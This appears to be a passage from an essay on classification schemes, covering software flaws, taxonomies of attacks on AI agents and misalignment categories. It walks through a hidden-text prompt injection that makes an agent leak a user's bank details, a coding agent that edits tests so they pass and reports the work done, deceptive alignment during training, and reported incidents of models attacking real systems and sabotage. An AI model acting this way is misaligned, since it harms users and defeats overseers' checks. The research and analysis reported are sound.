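| One label, with mixed cases counted as race conditions | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Every label that applies | 70% | 70% | 140% |

If a company counts a fraction t of the mixed cases as race conditions, the reported share of race conditions is 30 + 40t percent, which can be anything from 30 to 70. A company that changed its counting rule between two years could report that race conditions had more than doubled even though its flaws were the same.

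The last row gives the best estimate of what a repair would achieve. If each mixed flaw needs both conditions, eliminating race conditions would remove 70 flaws, and so would eliminating permission errors. Eliminating both would remove 70 + 70 − 40 = 100 flaws, not 140. The company therefore needs to know how many flaws have both labels. The two totals alone would show only that the number is between 40 and 70, because some of the 100 flaws might have neither label.

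### The case for one label

Defenders of exclusivity can reply that many users want the categories' shares of flaws to add up to 100 percent. MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends*, which arranges the CWE partly to track trends in reported flaws, puts each weakness type in only one category. However, the CWE-CVE Benchmark notes that one flaw may have several types, so the shares can still total more than 100 percent unless each flaw also gets a single type.

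Allowing several labels also gives analysts more opportunities to disagree. Suppose two analysts answer ten yes/no questions about each flaw and agree on each question 95 percent of the time, independently of the other questions. They will agree on all ten for only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent of the flaws. They may still agree well on any particular label, so this matters mainly to someone who needs the complete set of labels.

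People also forget to apply labels. *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) describes a draft of the CWE that listed HTTP request smuggling, an attack on web servers, under "web problems" but omitted cross-site scripting, one of the best-known web weaknesses. When a flaw can have several labels, a missing label may mean that it does not apply or that nobody considered it. Krsul's features distinguish "no" from "unknown", but then somebody has to answer every question.

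People can also add too many labels. Christey observes that one could call almost any flaw API abuse, since even a programmer who passes overlong text to a copying function breaks that function's rules. If classifiers added the label whenever they could defend it, the label would no longer distinguish one flaw from another. A single-label rule at least forces them to decide which description matters most.

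A taxonomy that allows several labels can still yield exclusive categories if each combination of labels is treated as a category. For example, "only a race condition", "only a permission error" and "both" do not overlap. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Krsul's 22 features about assumptions allow 2²², or more than four million, even if every answer is just yes or no.

A more practical compromise is to record every condition and use a written rule to mark one as primary. Landwehr and colleagues did something similar for the two flaws they gave a second genesis. The primary labels would add up to 100 percent, and someone searching for permission problems would still find xterm. The rule would still be a convention, so the company in the example would have to publish it with its chart.

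## Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems and of AI agent failures

People who classify attacks on AI systems must also choose whether to give each attack one label or several. Many of these attacks target AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and carry out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a web page or sending an email. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page. Someone has hidden instructions on the page, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to search the user's email for bank details and send them to a stranger. The agent follows the instructions, and the stranger receives the details.

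Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text a language model receives, and the attacker adds to it indirectly, through a page the agent reads. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in text meant to be data. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form meant for ordinary text.

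The attack on the agent needs at least three conditions:

- the agent follows instructions that it finds on a web page;
- it can read the user's private mail;
- it can send a message to a stranger without anyone's approval.

Without any one of these, the bank details would stay private, so the attack could fit several categories, as the xterm flaw did.

### What the categories describe

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, which produce text or images. They then group the attacks on each kind by the attacker's goal. They list four goals for attacks on generative systems: to stop others from using the system (availability), to make it misbehave in the attacker's favor (integrity), to obtain restricted information (privacy), and to get around the owner's restrictions on its use (misuse).

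The index adds a heading for supply chain attacks, such as tampering with a model before its users receive it. That heading describes the attacker's route, and an attacker who takes it presumably also has one of the four goals. The taxonomy handles other properties better by putting them on separate axes. These properties include the stage at which an attack happens and how much the attacker knows about the system.

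OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition of the first list as a guide to the most critical risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names the edition's ten categories, which are not based on a single principle of classification.

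Microsoft's original *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* divides agent failures by two clearer questions: whether they concern safety or security, and whether they are unique to agents or already existed in other AI systems. A failure classed as unique to agents may need to be reclassified if someone later finds it in an ordinary chatbot. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, which describe several different aspects of a failure.

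The table roughly sorts OWASP's ten categories and Microsoft's seven new ones by the aspect they describe.

| Aspect | OWASP, language models | Microsoft, new in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | prompt injection; supply chain risks; data and model poisoning | supply chain compromise; visual attack; session context contamination |
| The component involved | vector and embedding weaknesses | abuse of plugins and tool connections |
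| A weakness in the design | excessive agency; improper output handling | inter-agent trust escalation |
| The result | sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure; misinformation; unbounded consumption | goal hijacking; capability disclosure |

Microsoft's researchers noticed one of these mixtures and added goal hijacking, because "agent compromise" in the first version didn't sufficiently separate how an attacker gains influence over an agent from the aim of redirecting it. But their definition of capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details of its own construction, says it can happen through prompt injection from outside content, and that kind of injection has its own category.

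The MIT AI Risk Repository uses two taxonomies to try to separate causes from effects. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built two because they noticed that some existing frameworks classify risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do, and that neither kind of category fit the other kind of framework well. By the March 2026 version, they had used the taxonomies to sort 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

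The AI Risk Repository's Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each of these three factors also has an "Other" option. The repository's Domain Taxonomy groups risks into seven areas, such as misinformation, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that the Domain Taxonomy still contains causes. For example, its seventh area, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes a lack of robustness, which can lead to many of the harms in the other six areas. The paper proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources.

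### The hidden instructions in six sets of categories

The web page attack fits several categories in each scheme.

| Scheme | Categories that fit | Main source of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | integrity violation; privacy compromise | one attack violates two properties |
| Microsoft, 2026 | cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking; possibly visual attack or human-in-the-loop bypass | mixed grounds of division; level of abstraction |
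| OWASP, language models | prompt injection; excessive agency; sensitive information disclosure | mixed grounds of division |
| OWASP, agents | agent goal hijack; tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | mixed grounds of division; point of view |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | human, AI or other; intentional or unintentional; after deployment | point of view |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | compromise of privacy; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks; possibly lack of robustness | mixed grounds of division |

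OWASP's list for language models shows the effect of mixed grounds most clearly. Of the first three entries on the 2026 list, "prompt injection" describes what the attacker did, "excessive agency" describes the powers the designers gave the agent, and "sensitive information disclosure" describes the result. All three can apply to the same attack, even if everyone looks at it from the same point of view and in the same detail.

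The overlap in the NIST taxonomy has a different source. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and explain that some classes of attack appear several times because one technique can serve different goals. This repetition would not break exclusivity if each individual attack had just one goal, but the web page attack fits both integrity and privacy. The attacker makes the agent do something its user never asked for, which violates integrity, in order to obtain private data.

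Vassilev and colleagues discuss nearly the same case. They classify forwarding emails to an attacker's inbox as a privacy attack and hijacking an agent as an integrity attack. They call an attack that instructs a model to gather and leak information about its user "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks". Classifying attacks by their final goal would put the web page attack under privacy, but it would not settle where to put an attack if the attacker wants both the bank details and a false summary of the page.

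Counting attack classes by index number could also mislead, because it would count indirect prompt injection once and model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) three times. Indirect prompt injection has the same number under all three goals, but model poisoning has different numbers under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. The numbering may change, because the NIST web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

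An attack's category in Microsoft's taxonomy also depends on how the agent reads the page. If the agent reads the page's text, the attack is cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for instructions that arrive in outside content. If the agent uses a screenshot, as some do, the attack may also be a visual attack, such as text too small for people to read or buttons outside the visible part of the screen. The two categories overlap because they are at different levels of abstraction, and a visual attack is a more specific description of a prompt injection.

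Two more labels depend on details of the case. Microsoft reserves goal hijacking for instructions that look like part of the legitimate task, so a hidden paragraph headed "steps for completing the summary" would fit the label better than a bare order to steal bank details. If the agent had to ask before sending the email, and the user clicked "approve" out of habit, the attack would also involve human-in-the-loop bypass. In a year of testing agents by attacking them, Microsoft's researchers exploited this failure more consistently than any other. They often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning, which plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Many realistic attacks will therefore need several labels.

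One definition in OWASP's list for agents overlaps with other categories on the list. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, agent goal hijack means manipulating an agent's input to change its goals, and the definition mentions data theft as one result. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) lists tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse as separate categories. If a hijacked agent emails stolen data to an attacker, the attack is tool misuse at the level of the mail program, because the agent sent an ordinary email for a bad purpose. At the level of the user's account, it is privilege abuse, because the agent, like xterm, used its own broad access on behalf of someone who should not have that access.

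Point of view matters most in the Causal Taxonomy. A human wrote the hidden instructions and an AI system carried them out. The attacker intended the leak, but the user and the developer did not. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but this does not settle whose goal counts. The coding may depend on how the source framework words the risk, because they follow its descriptions. For example, "Criminals can steal data by hiding instructions in web pages" points to a human cause, while "agents may leak data after reading hostile pages" points to an AI cause.

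A risk that fits more than one answer to a causal question goes under "Other". This makes the answers mutually exclusive, but it leaves about a fifth of the coded risks under "Other" on the question of who causes them. Some of these risks arise from people and AI systems together, and others have a cause that the original authors left unclear. The web page attack belongs under "Other" because it arises from a person and an AI system together.

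Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several areas of their Domain Taxonomy, and they choose the single most relevant one. For example, AI-generated disinformation fits both misinformation and malicious use. The web page attack is similarly hard to place, because their definition of security vulnerabilities and attacks includes privacy breaches among the results. A coder has to decide whether the attack or the breach is more relevant, and the definitions do not rank them.

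### Completeness

None of these schemes is presented as covering every attack or failure. Vassilev and colleagues write that they do not intend to survey all the research, which by July 2024 included more than 11,000 papers written since 2021. They also leave out conventional attacks on the computers that run AI systems, and failures that happen without an attacker. If someone stole the bank details by guessing the password to the mail server, the theft would belong in an ordinary security taxonomy, even if an AI agent also used the server.

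OWASP's list leaves out some risks by design because it is limited to ten. Microsoft calls its taxonomy a living document. Its researchers based the first version largely on interviews and on thinking through possible attacks. Later tests confirmed some of their predictions, refuted others, and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. For example, the first version had no dedicated category for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

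Slattery and colleagues revised their categories repeatedly until they could code all the relevant risks in their collection. The resulting Domain Taxonomy is more complete than most of its sources, which covered an average of eight of its 24 subdomains. Only 7 percent of them mentioned risks from interactions between AI agents. The collection is unusually broad, but the taxonomy would still miss any risk absent from all 74 frameworks in it.

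*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of a taxonomy of errors that agents make when they discuss a problem with each other. People first described the errors in their own words, without choosing from a list. The researchers then checked whether each error fit the taxonomy. Of these errors, 93.4 percent fit a specific category and 98.1 percent fit a broader parent category. This method keeps people from finding only the kinds of error they have been told to look for. The errors that fit a parent category but no specific one show where the lower level may have gaps.

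### Agreement about agent failures

The best-known taxonomy of failures in teams of agents is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues developed in 2025. They read more than 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did during a task) and derived 14 types of failure from the ones they saw. The types fall into three groups: problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents (such as ignoring each other's information), and inadequate checking of the result. They do not claim that these types cover every failure.

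Three annotators independently labeled 15 traces, in three rounds of five. Their kappa was only 0.24 in the first round. After they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, kappa averaged 0.88 over the next two rounds.

This large improvement shows that the annotators could learn to use the categories consistently on traces they had not discussed. As with the smart contract experts, though, part of the improvement may come from shared habits that are not in the written definitions.

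Cemri and colleagues also gave a language model the definitions and some labeled examples and had it label traces. Its labels agreed with those of human experts with a kappa of 0.77. Because the model had not taken part in the annotators' discussions, this is some evidence that the written material conveys what the annotators meant, though the examples may also have conveyed some of their labeling habits.

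*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later applied MAST to three failures in which teams of agents estimated probabilities badly. Two were clear instances of MAST categories, a breakdown in communication and a failure to check earlier work. In the third, the agents settled on a middle value instead of resolving their disagreement. The paper matches this only loosely to a category for agents that understand the same target differently, because these agents failed by agreeing too readily.

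*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 breakdowns in services that run AI models into four root causes. As with MAST, there was a training stage, in which two people labeled about a fifth of the cases, settled their disagreements and improved the rulebook. Five engineers then divided up the cases, and the researchers labeled 31 of them again as a check. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. More people used the rulebook than in the MAST test, but four causes are also easier to tell apart than 14 types of failure.

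The most impressive figure, a kappa of 1.00, comes from a small test in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). An engineer at Meta received six category definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents in which measurement errors had misled the people building or running AI systems. The engineer saw no examples and did not discuss the labels beforehand, yet chose the same category as the paper's sole author every time.

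Twenty incidents are too few to rule out occasional disagreement. Two people who disagree on 10 percent of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about 12 percent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The engineer also marked four incidents as ambiguous. In one of these, both people happened to label the incident by its consequence, and a third person labeling by cause might have chosen differently. *Evaluation Blindness* also discloses that it cites a paper by the engineer, so the engineer and the author may have thought about such failures in similar ways.

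Other results are much lower. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged recordings of agents working together on puzzles. One question was, roughly, whether the agents had shared and confirmed the facts they were relying on, and agreement on it was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. The experts were not choosing among many categories, so overlap between categories cannot explain the low agreement. They probably had different standards for how much confirmation is enough.

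*Understanding Communication Failures* falls between these extremes. Its annotators could give an error several labels, so the researchers measured agreement by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one annotator marks "ignored evidence" and "false agreement", and the other marks only "false agreement", J is 1/2. The annotators reached 0.82 for the broad parent categories and 0.73 for the specific ones. Unlike kappa, these figures do not correct for chance agreement.

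The researchers also compared an automatic labeler with the final human labels, but used a different measure, F1, which scored 0.91 and 0.84. This looks better than the agreement between people, but F1 gives higher values for the same amount of overlap. For a single pair of label sets,

F1 = 2J / (1 + J),

so 0.82 and 0.73 on the Jaccard index correspond to about 0.90 and 0.84 on F1. The program therefore matched the final labels about as well as the people matched each other.

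Language models can also disagree with each other when they classify failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75 percent of the failures in its tests of agent teams were silent, meaning that the agents gave a plausible but unusable answer without any error message. When three other language models judged what had gone wrong, they sometimes chose different categories, although all had the same definitions. These judges saw only the agents' final answer and the correct one. Different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, so the judges could not have identified which mistake had occurred from clearer definitions alone.

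### Agreement about incidents

People who classify incidents from public reports have even less information. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, and coders independently labeled 150 of them twice. Agreement on the kind of harm was acceptable, but agreement on how the system failed was only moderate, below the conventional threshold of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers therefore treat all findings that depend on the failure categories as provisional.

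The difference makes sense because a news report about a harmed child will normally describe the harm, but the journalist may not know whether the model, a missing filter or the way the company used the product caused it. Similarly, a bank customer could report the theft in the web page attack without learning that the page contained hidden instructions.

People may also disagree about whether something is an incident. Suppose the agent tries to send the bank details but the mail program blocks the message. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the definitions used by two public databases. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, so the blocked message could count as an incident there. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and classifies events that could plausibly lead to one as "hazards".

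*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that three incidents it cites might not qualify as incidents under some definitions. It also warns that people classify incidents and harms differently depending on their experience and understanding, and recommends regular audits of the databases. The audits would need more than one person to label each case independently to measure these differences.

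### Lists for planning and lists for counting

These problems matter much less if people use a taxonomy only to think of what could go wrong. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first version of the company's taxonomy, which was meant to help the industry think through the failures of agents. The 2026 update calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells developers to ask, for each category, whether the failure could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it.

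Overlap between categories can even help developers plan defenses. Developers who went through OWASP's list for language models would encounter the web page attack three times. Under prompt injection, they might try to make the agent ignore instructions in outside content. Under excessive agency, they might stop it from writing to unknown addresses. Under sensitive information disclosure, they might keep bank details out of its reach. If the list put the attack only under prompt injection, they might rely on the first defense, which Vassilev and colleagues warn cannot offer full protection. A missing category is worse for planning than an overlapping one, because people may never think of the failure.

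Counting incidents by category requires stricter rules. OWASP drew on research into thousands of real incidents for its 2026 list. If someone ranked the categories by giving each incident one label, attacks like the one on the web page could raise any of the top three, depending on the rule for choosing the label.

The AI Risk Repository is useful for planning, and Slattery and colleagues recommend its subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. They also suggest that regulators could design interventions using the shares of risks attributed to people (38 percent) and to AI systems (42 percent). The data support this use less well, because the shares measure how often existing frameworks describe each kind of cause, and a risk that appears in many frameworks counts many times even if it rarely happens. Only one person coded each risk, though the team discussed some of them, and Slattery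 and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

No public database yet provides consistent counts for all its incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, some for causes and some for harms, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Comparisons between categories may therefore partly reflect which incidents people have labeled.

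*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that a database that overcounts some incidents can still give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. This makes the totals more useful, but it does not make the shares of different categories reliable, because people notice a car crash more easily than a hidden instruction. Crashes could make up a growing share of reports even while attacks on agents were growing faster.

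## Categories of AI misalignment that depend on hidden causes

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program that fails its tests. The agent instead edits the tests so that the program passes, then reports that the work is done. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often behave in similar ways, writing the expected answers straight into a program or exploiting the tests that check their work.

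Nobody attacked this agent, so a taxonomy of attacks does not cover the case. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend. They have named several kinds of misalignment, most of them by cause, and the edited tests alone do not show the cause.

### What each category refers to

Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each attempt a reward, and training makes whatever behavior earned a high reward more likely.

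*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" for cases where the designer's formal objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same thing as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It attributes such behavior to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning method. In one of its cases, an agent was meant to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over.

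An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another. If training could produce two programs that score about the same on the training tasks but behave differently in a new situation, the score does not determine which one the developers will get. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal but competently pursues another.

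The remaining terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what the programmers want, what training rewards, and what the trained model pursues. Outer misalignment is a gap between the first two, and inner misalignment is a gap between the last two. In the paper's sense, a model has its own objective only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on a goal represented inside it. The paper stresses that this depends on internal structure, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything.

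Deceptive alignment is a special case of inner misalignment in which the model acts as if it shared the rewarded objective so that training will not change it. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions: the model's objective must extend beyond the next training update, the model must represent roughly what training selects for, and it must predict that the threat of modification will end. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible in five rounds, of which only the first two are training. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

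| Category | What distinguishes it | What one would have to know about the edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | a fault in the training signal | whether the grader rewarded edited tests |
| Goal misgeneralization | competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a new situation, after correct feedback | which situations came up in training, and whether the agent could have fixed the program |
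| Outer misalignment | a gap between the developers' wishes and the rewarded objective | what the objective was, even for situations that never came up |
| Inner misalignment | a gap between the rewarded objective and the model's own | whether the agent has an objective, and what it is |
| Deceptive alignment | the model's reason for behaving well in training | whether it left tests alone to avoid modification |

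The table divides misalignment by at least three different criteria: a fault in the signal, behavior in new situations, and the model's reasons. The categories therefore overlap, and a deceptively aligned agent fits three rows at once. Shah and colleagues equate outer misalignment with specification gaming and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralization, but they define a goal by observed behavior, while Hubinger and colleagues mean something inside the model.

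Authors also disagree about which categories contain which. Shah and colleagues treat a learned model with its own objective as one type of goal misgeneralization, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the two as separate routes to a bad goal. Krakovna and colleagues put reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever measures its success, under specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be seen as goal misgeneralization, and that a faulty objective and bad generalization can occur together. Editing the tests is close to reward tampering if those tests determine the reward.

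### Four histories of the same edit

Suppose first that the grader ran whatever tests were in the project when the agent finished, and that on some training tasks the agent edited those tests and got full marks. This is specification gaming, and anyone with the training records can confirm it.

In a second history, the test files were locked during training, so the agent could pass only by repairing the program. After release, it had permission to edit them. Every reward in training had gone to a correct repair, which suggests goal misgeneralization, because "fix the program" and "make the tests pass" had earned the same rewards. But the grader would also have accepted edited tests if the agent had been able to produce any. The failure is inner if the objective is defined by what the grader did in training, and outer if it is defined by what the grader would have done. No further fact about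 the agent can determine which definition to use.

A third agent could edit tests during training and was penalized whenever it did. It stopped because it expected training to change it otherwise, and started again when it believed training was over. This is deceptive alignment, but the records would look the same for an agent that learned to repair programs honestly in training and later began editing tests because something about the new setting was unfamiliar.

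The agent may also have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the tests were out of date. The last possibility is that it couldn't find the bug, which Shah and colleagues would call a failure of capability. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna calls the line between specification gaming and capability failure a judgment call for language models.

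The agent's written reasoning can help, but it is weak evidence of motive. MIRI quotes a finding that 72 percent of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, and that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that had made an honest mistake would also present its work that way. Krsul's difficulty with the programmer's intention applies here too, and it is also uncertain whether the agent has an intention at all.

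### The dispute over "outer" and "inner"

The second history is a version of a puzzle from Rohin Shah's *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (2023). Shah gave a short quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, an AI system writes changes to a codebase, and during training people approve the useful ones without ever making a mistake. After release, the system forces captive humans to approve useless changes all day. The second scenario adds only that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes to win people's trust.

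A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner. The second is the first with more information, so the first should have been ambiguous or inner. This is a small, informal test, and Shah reports that people changed their minds quickly in discussion. One commenter reasonably argued that the first scenario was ambiguous but probably outer, and that the extra detail changed the odds. Shah doubted that many others had thought of it that way.

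Shah considers three ways to make the categories precise. One compares objectives, which requires deciding on rewards for situations that never occurred. Another uses the feedback on the actual training data. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalized badly from it. This suits the locked test files better, but "good feedback" still needs a definition. If good feedback rewards only good results, the deceptive system in the second scenario is an inner failure. If it must also reward only good reasons, the same system is an outer failure, because people rewarded useful work that the system did to trick them.

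The third way is to classify failures by their main cause. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes to separate failures caused primarily by incorrect training rewards from those caused primarily by a model's inductive biases, the tendencies that make it generalize one way rather than another. Shah thinks this is an improvement for informal thinking but hard to make exact, since a failure often has no single root cause. If an agent received credit for edited tests in three training tasks out of a million, nobody could say whether those three explain what it does later.

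Other researchers defended the distinction but did not always draw it the same way. A commenter on Shah's post argued that it is meaningful as long as training rewards only external behavior, and classed both scenarios as inner because training never rewarded behavior the programmers did not want. Another leaned toward treating both as problems of reward specification. John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, arguing that if the training process optimizes successfully, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer failure. Under the rule based on actual feedback, the same failure would be inner.

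A later reply, *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, attributes the disagreement to an unstated division of responsibility between the training process and the reward function. People feel that a narrow AI system should learn to avoid kidnapping without a special penalty for it, so they hold the training process responsible. For a more general system, they may expect the reward function to penalize kidnapping. The paper proposes stating in advance what each is responsible for. This would make classifications more repeatable within a project, but two projects could still divide the responsibilities differently.

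Alex Turner objected to the research strategy behind the terms. As CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarizes his argument, one common plan is to capture what people want in a training objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step adds either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a failure could count as "inner misalignment" even though the model was never supposed to care about its reward.

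People have also disagreed about how to classify published scenarios. A DeepMind team grouped scenarios of how AI might cause a catastrophe by technical cause, and put one by Cohen under specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* describes it as closer to goal misgeneralization. Both classifications were based on the same written scenario, and no training records were missing, so better evidence would not have settled the disagreement.

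### Experiments on finding the cause

Researchers can build models with a known hidden behavior and see whether an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. It used two methods to instill each behavior and two to keep the model from disclosing it. An investigating agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

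The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had another model write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Success depended heavily on how the target had learned the behavior. With that tool, the investigator reached 86.6 percent on one group of models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best conversational ones.

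An audit can do better when a person takes part and the model does not try to hide its misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Working from an automated agent's results, the auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone surfaced only one saboteur, because its summaries missed the incriminating transcripts among thousands of others. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so the result is only weak evidence about whether audits can catch deceptive alignment.

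Both experiments tested whether an auditor could find out what a model does. An auditor who reports "this agent edits tests" meets that standard but still cannot choose a row in the table.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested a possible cause directly. They wanted to know whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and another authority, such as the developer, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the preferences. If r is the share of programs with comprehensions, G the grader and D the developer, with + for liking them and − for disliking them, the measure is

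grader gap = r(G+, D−) − r(G−, D+).

If the first copy used comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 10 percent, the gap would be 80 points in the grader's favor. The average gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5. It also tended to grow over a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

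The same method could be tried on the test-editing agent. If it stopped editing tests once it believed that graders reject edits, then its beliefs about graders were a cause of the edits. If it kept editing, the edits might be a habit, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about rewards. But their measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the category of deceptive alignment depends on that distinction.

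### What reward hacking leads to

A category is more useful if it predicts something else about its members. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew were open to reward hacking. The trained model made unauthorized attacks in simulated security tests, which the starting model never did, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of the problem.

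Other training setups gave milder results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report that reward hacking led to some broader misbehavior in models trained outside a company's own systems. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several hacks and sometimes found new ones, but did not become more broadly misaligned. "Reward hacker" accurately describes the models in all three studies, but a developer cannot tell from that label alone whether the edited tests are the whole problem or a small part of it.

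### Claims that a failure is new, rare or fixed

Anthropic had to revise one of its own classifications in 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it reclassified them as misalignment, consisting of biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic regretted basing strong claims about the models' beliefs solely on what the models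 said they believed.

Anthropic says that the failures were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not a new kind of misalignment, since earlier models had shown both biased reasoning and recklessness. That is true of those two categories, but a narrower one, such as "attacks on real outsiders during a test", might well have been new. A novel failure can fit an existing category if the category is broad enough, as Rowhammer can fit under "improper validation".

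Frequency also depends on the category and the denominator. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Anthropic found no other cases as severe in its widest search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a closer look. Seven runs are about one in 69 million of all the transcripts, or one in 1.3 million of those that needed a closer look. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

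A low count of hidden motives may only reflect weak detection. If an auditor with the basic success rate in AuditBench examined 100 models that each had one hidden behavior, it would find about 35 of them on average and miss the other 65. Krakovna counts more than 70 examples of specification gaming and considers the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker. But researchers collected or built many of the published examples because they were striking, so the examples can't be used to estimate a rate.

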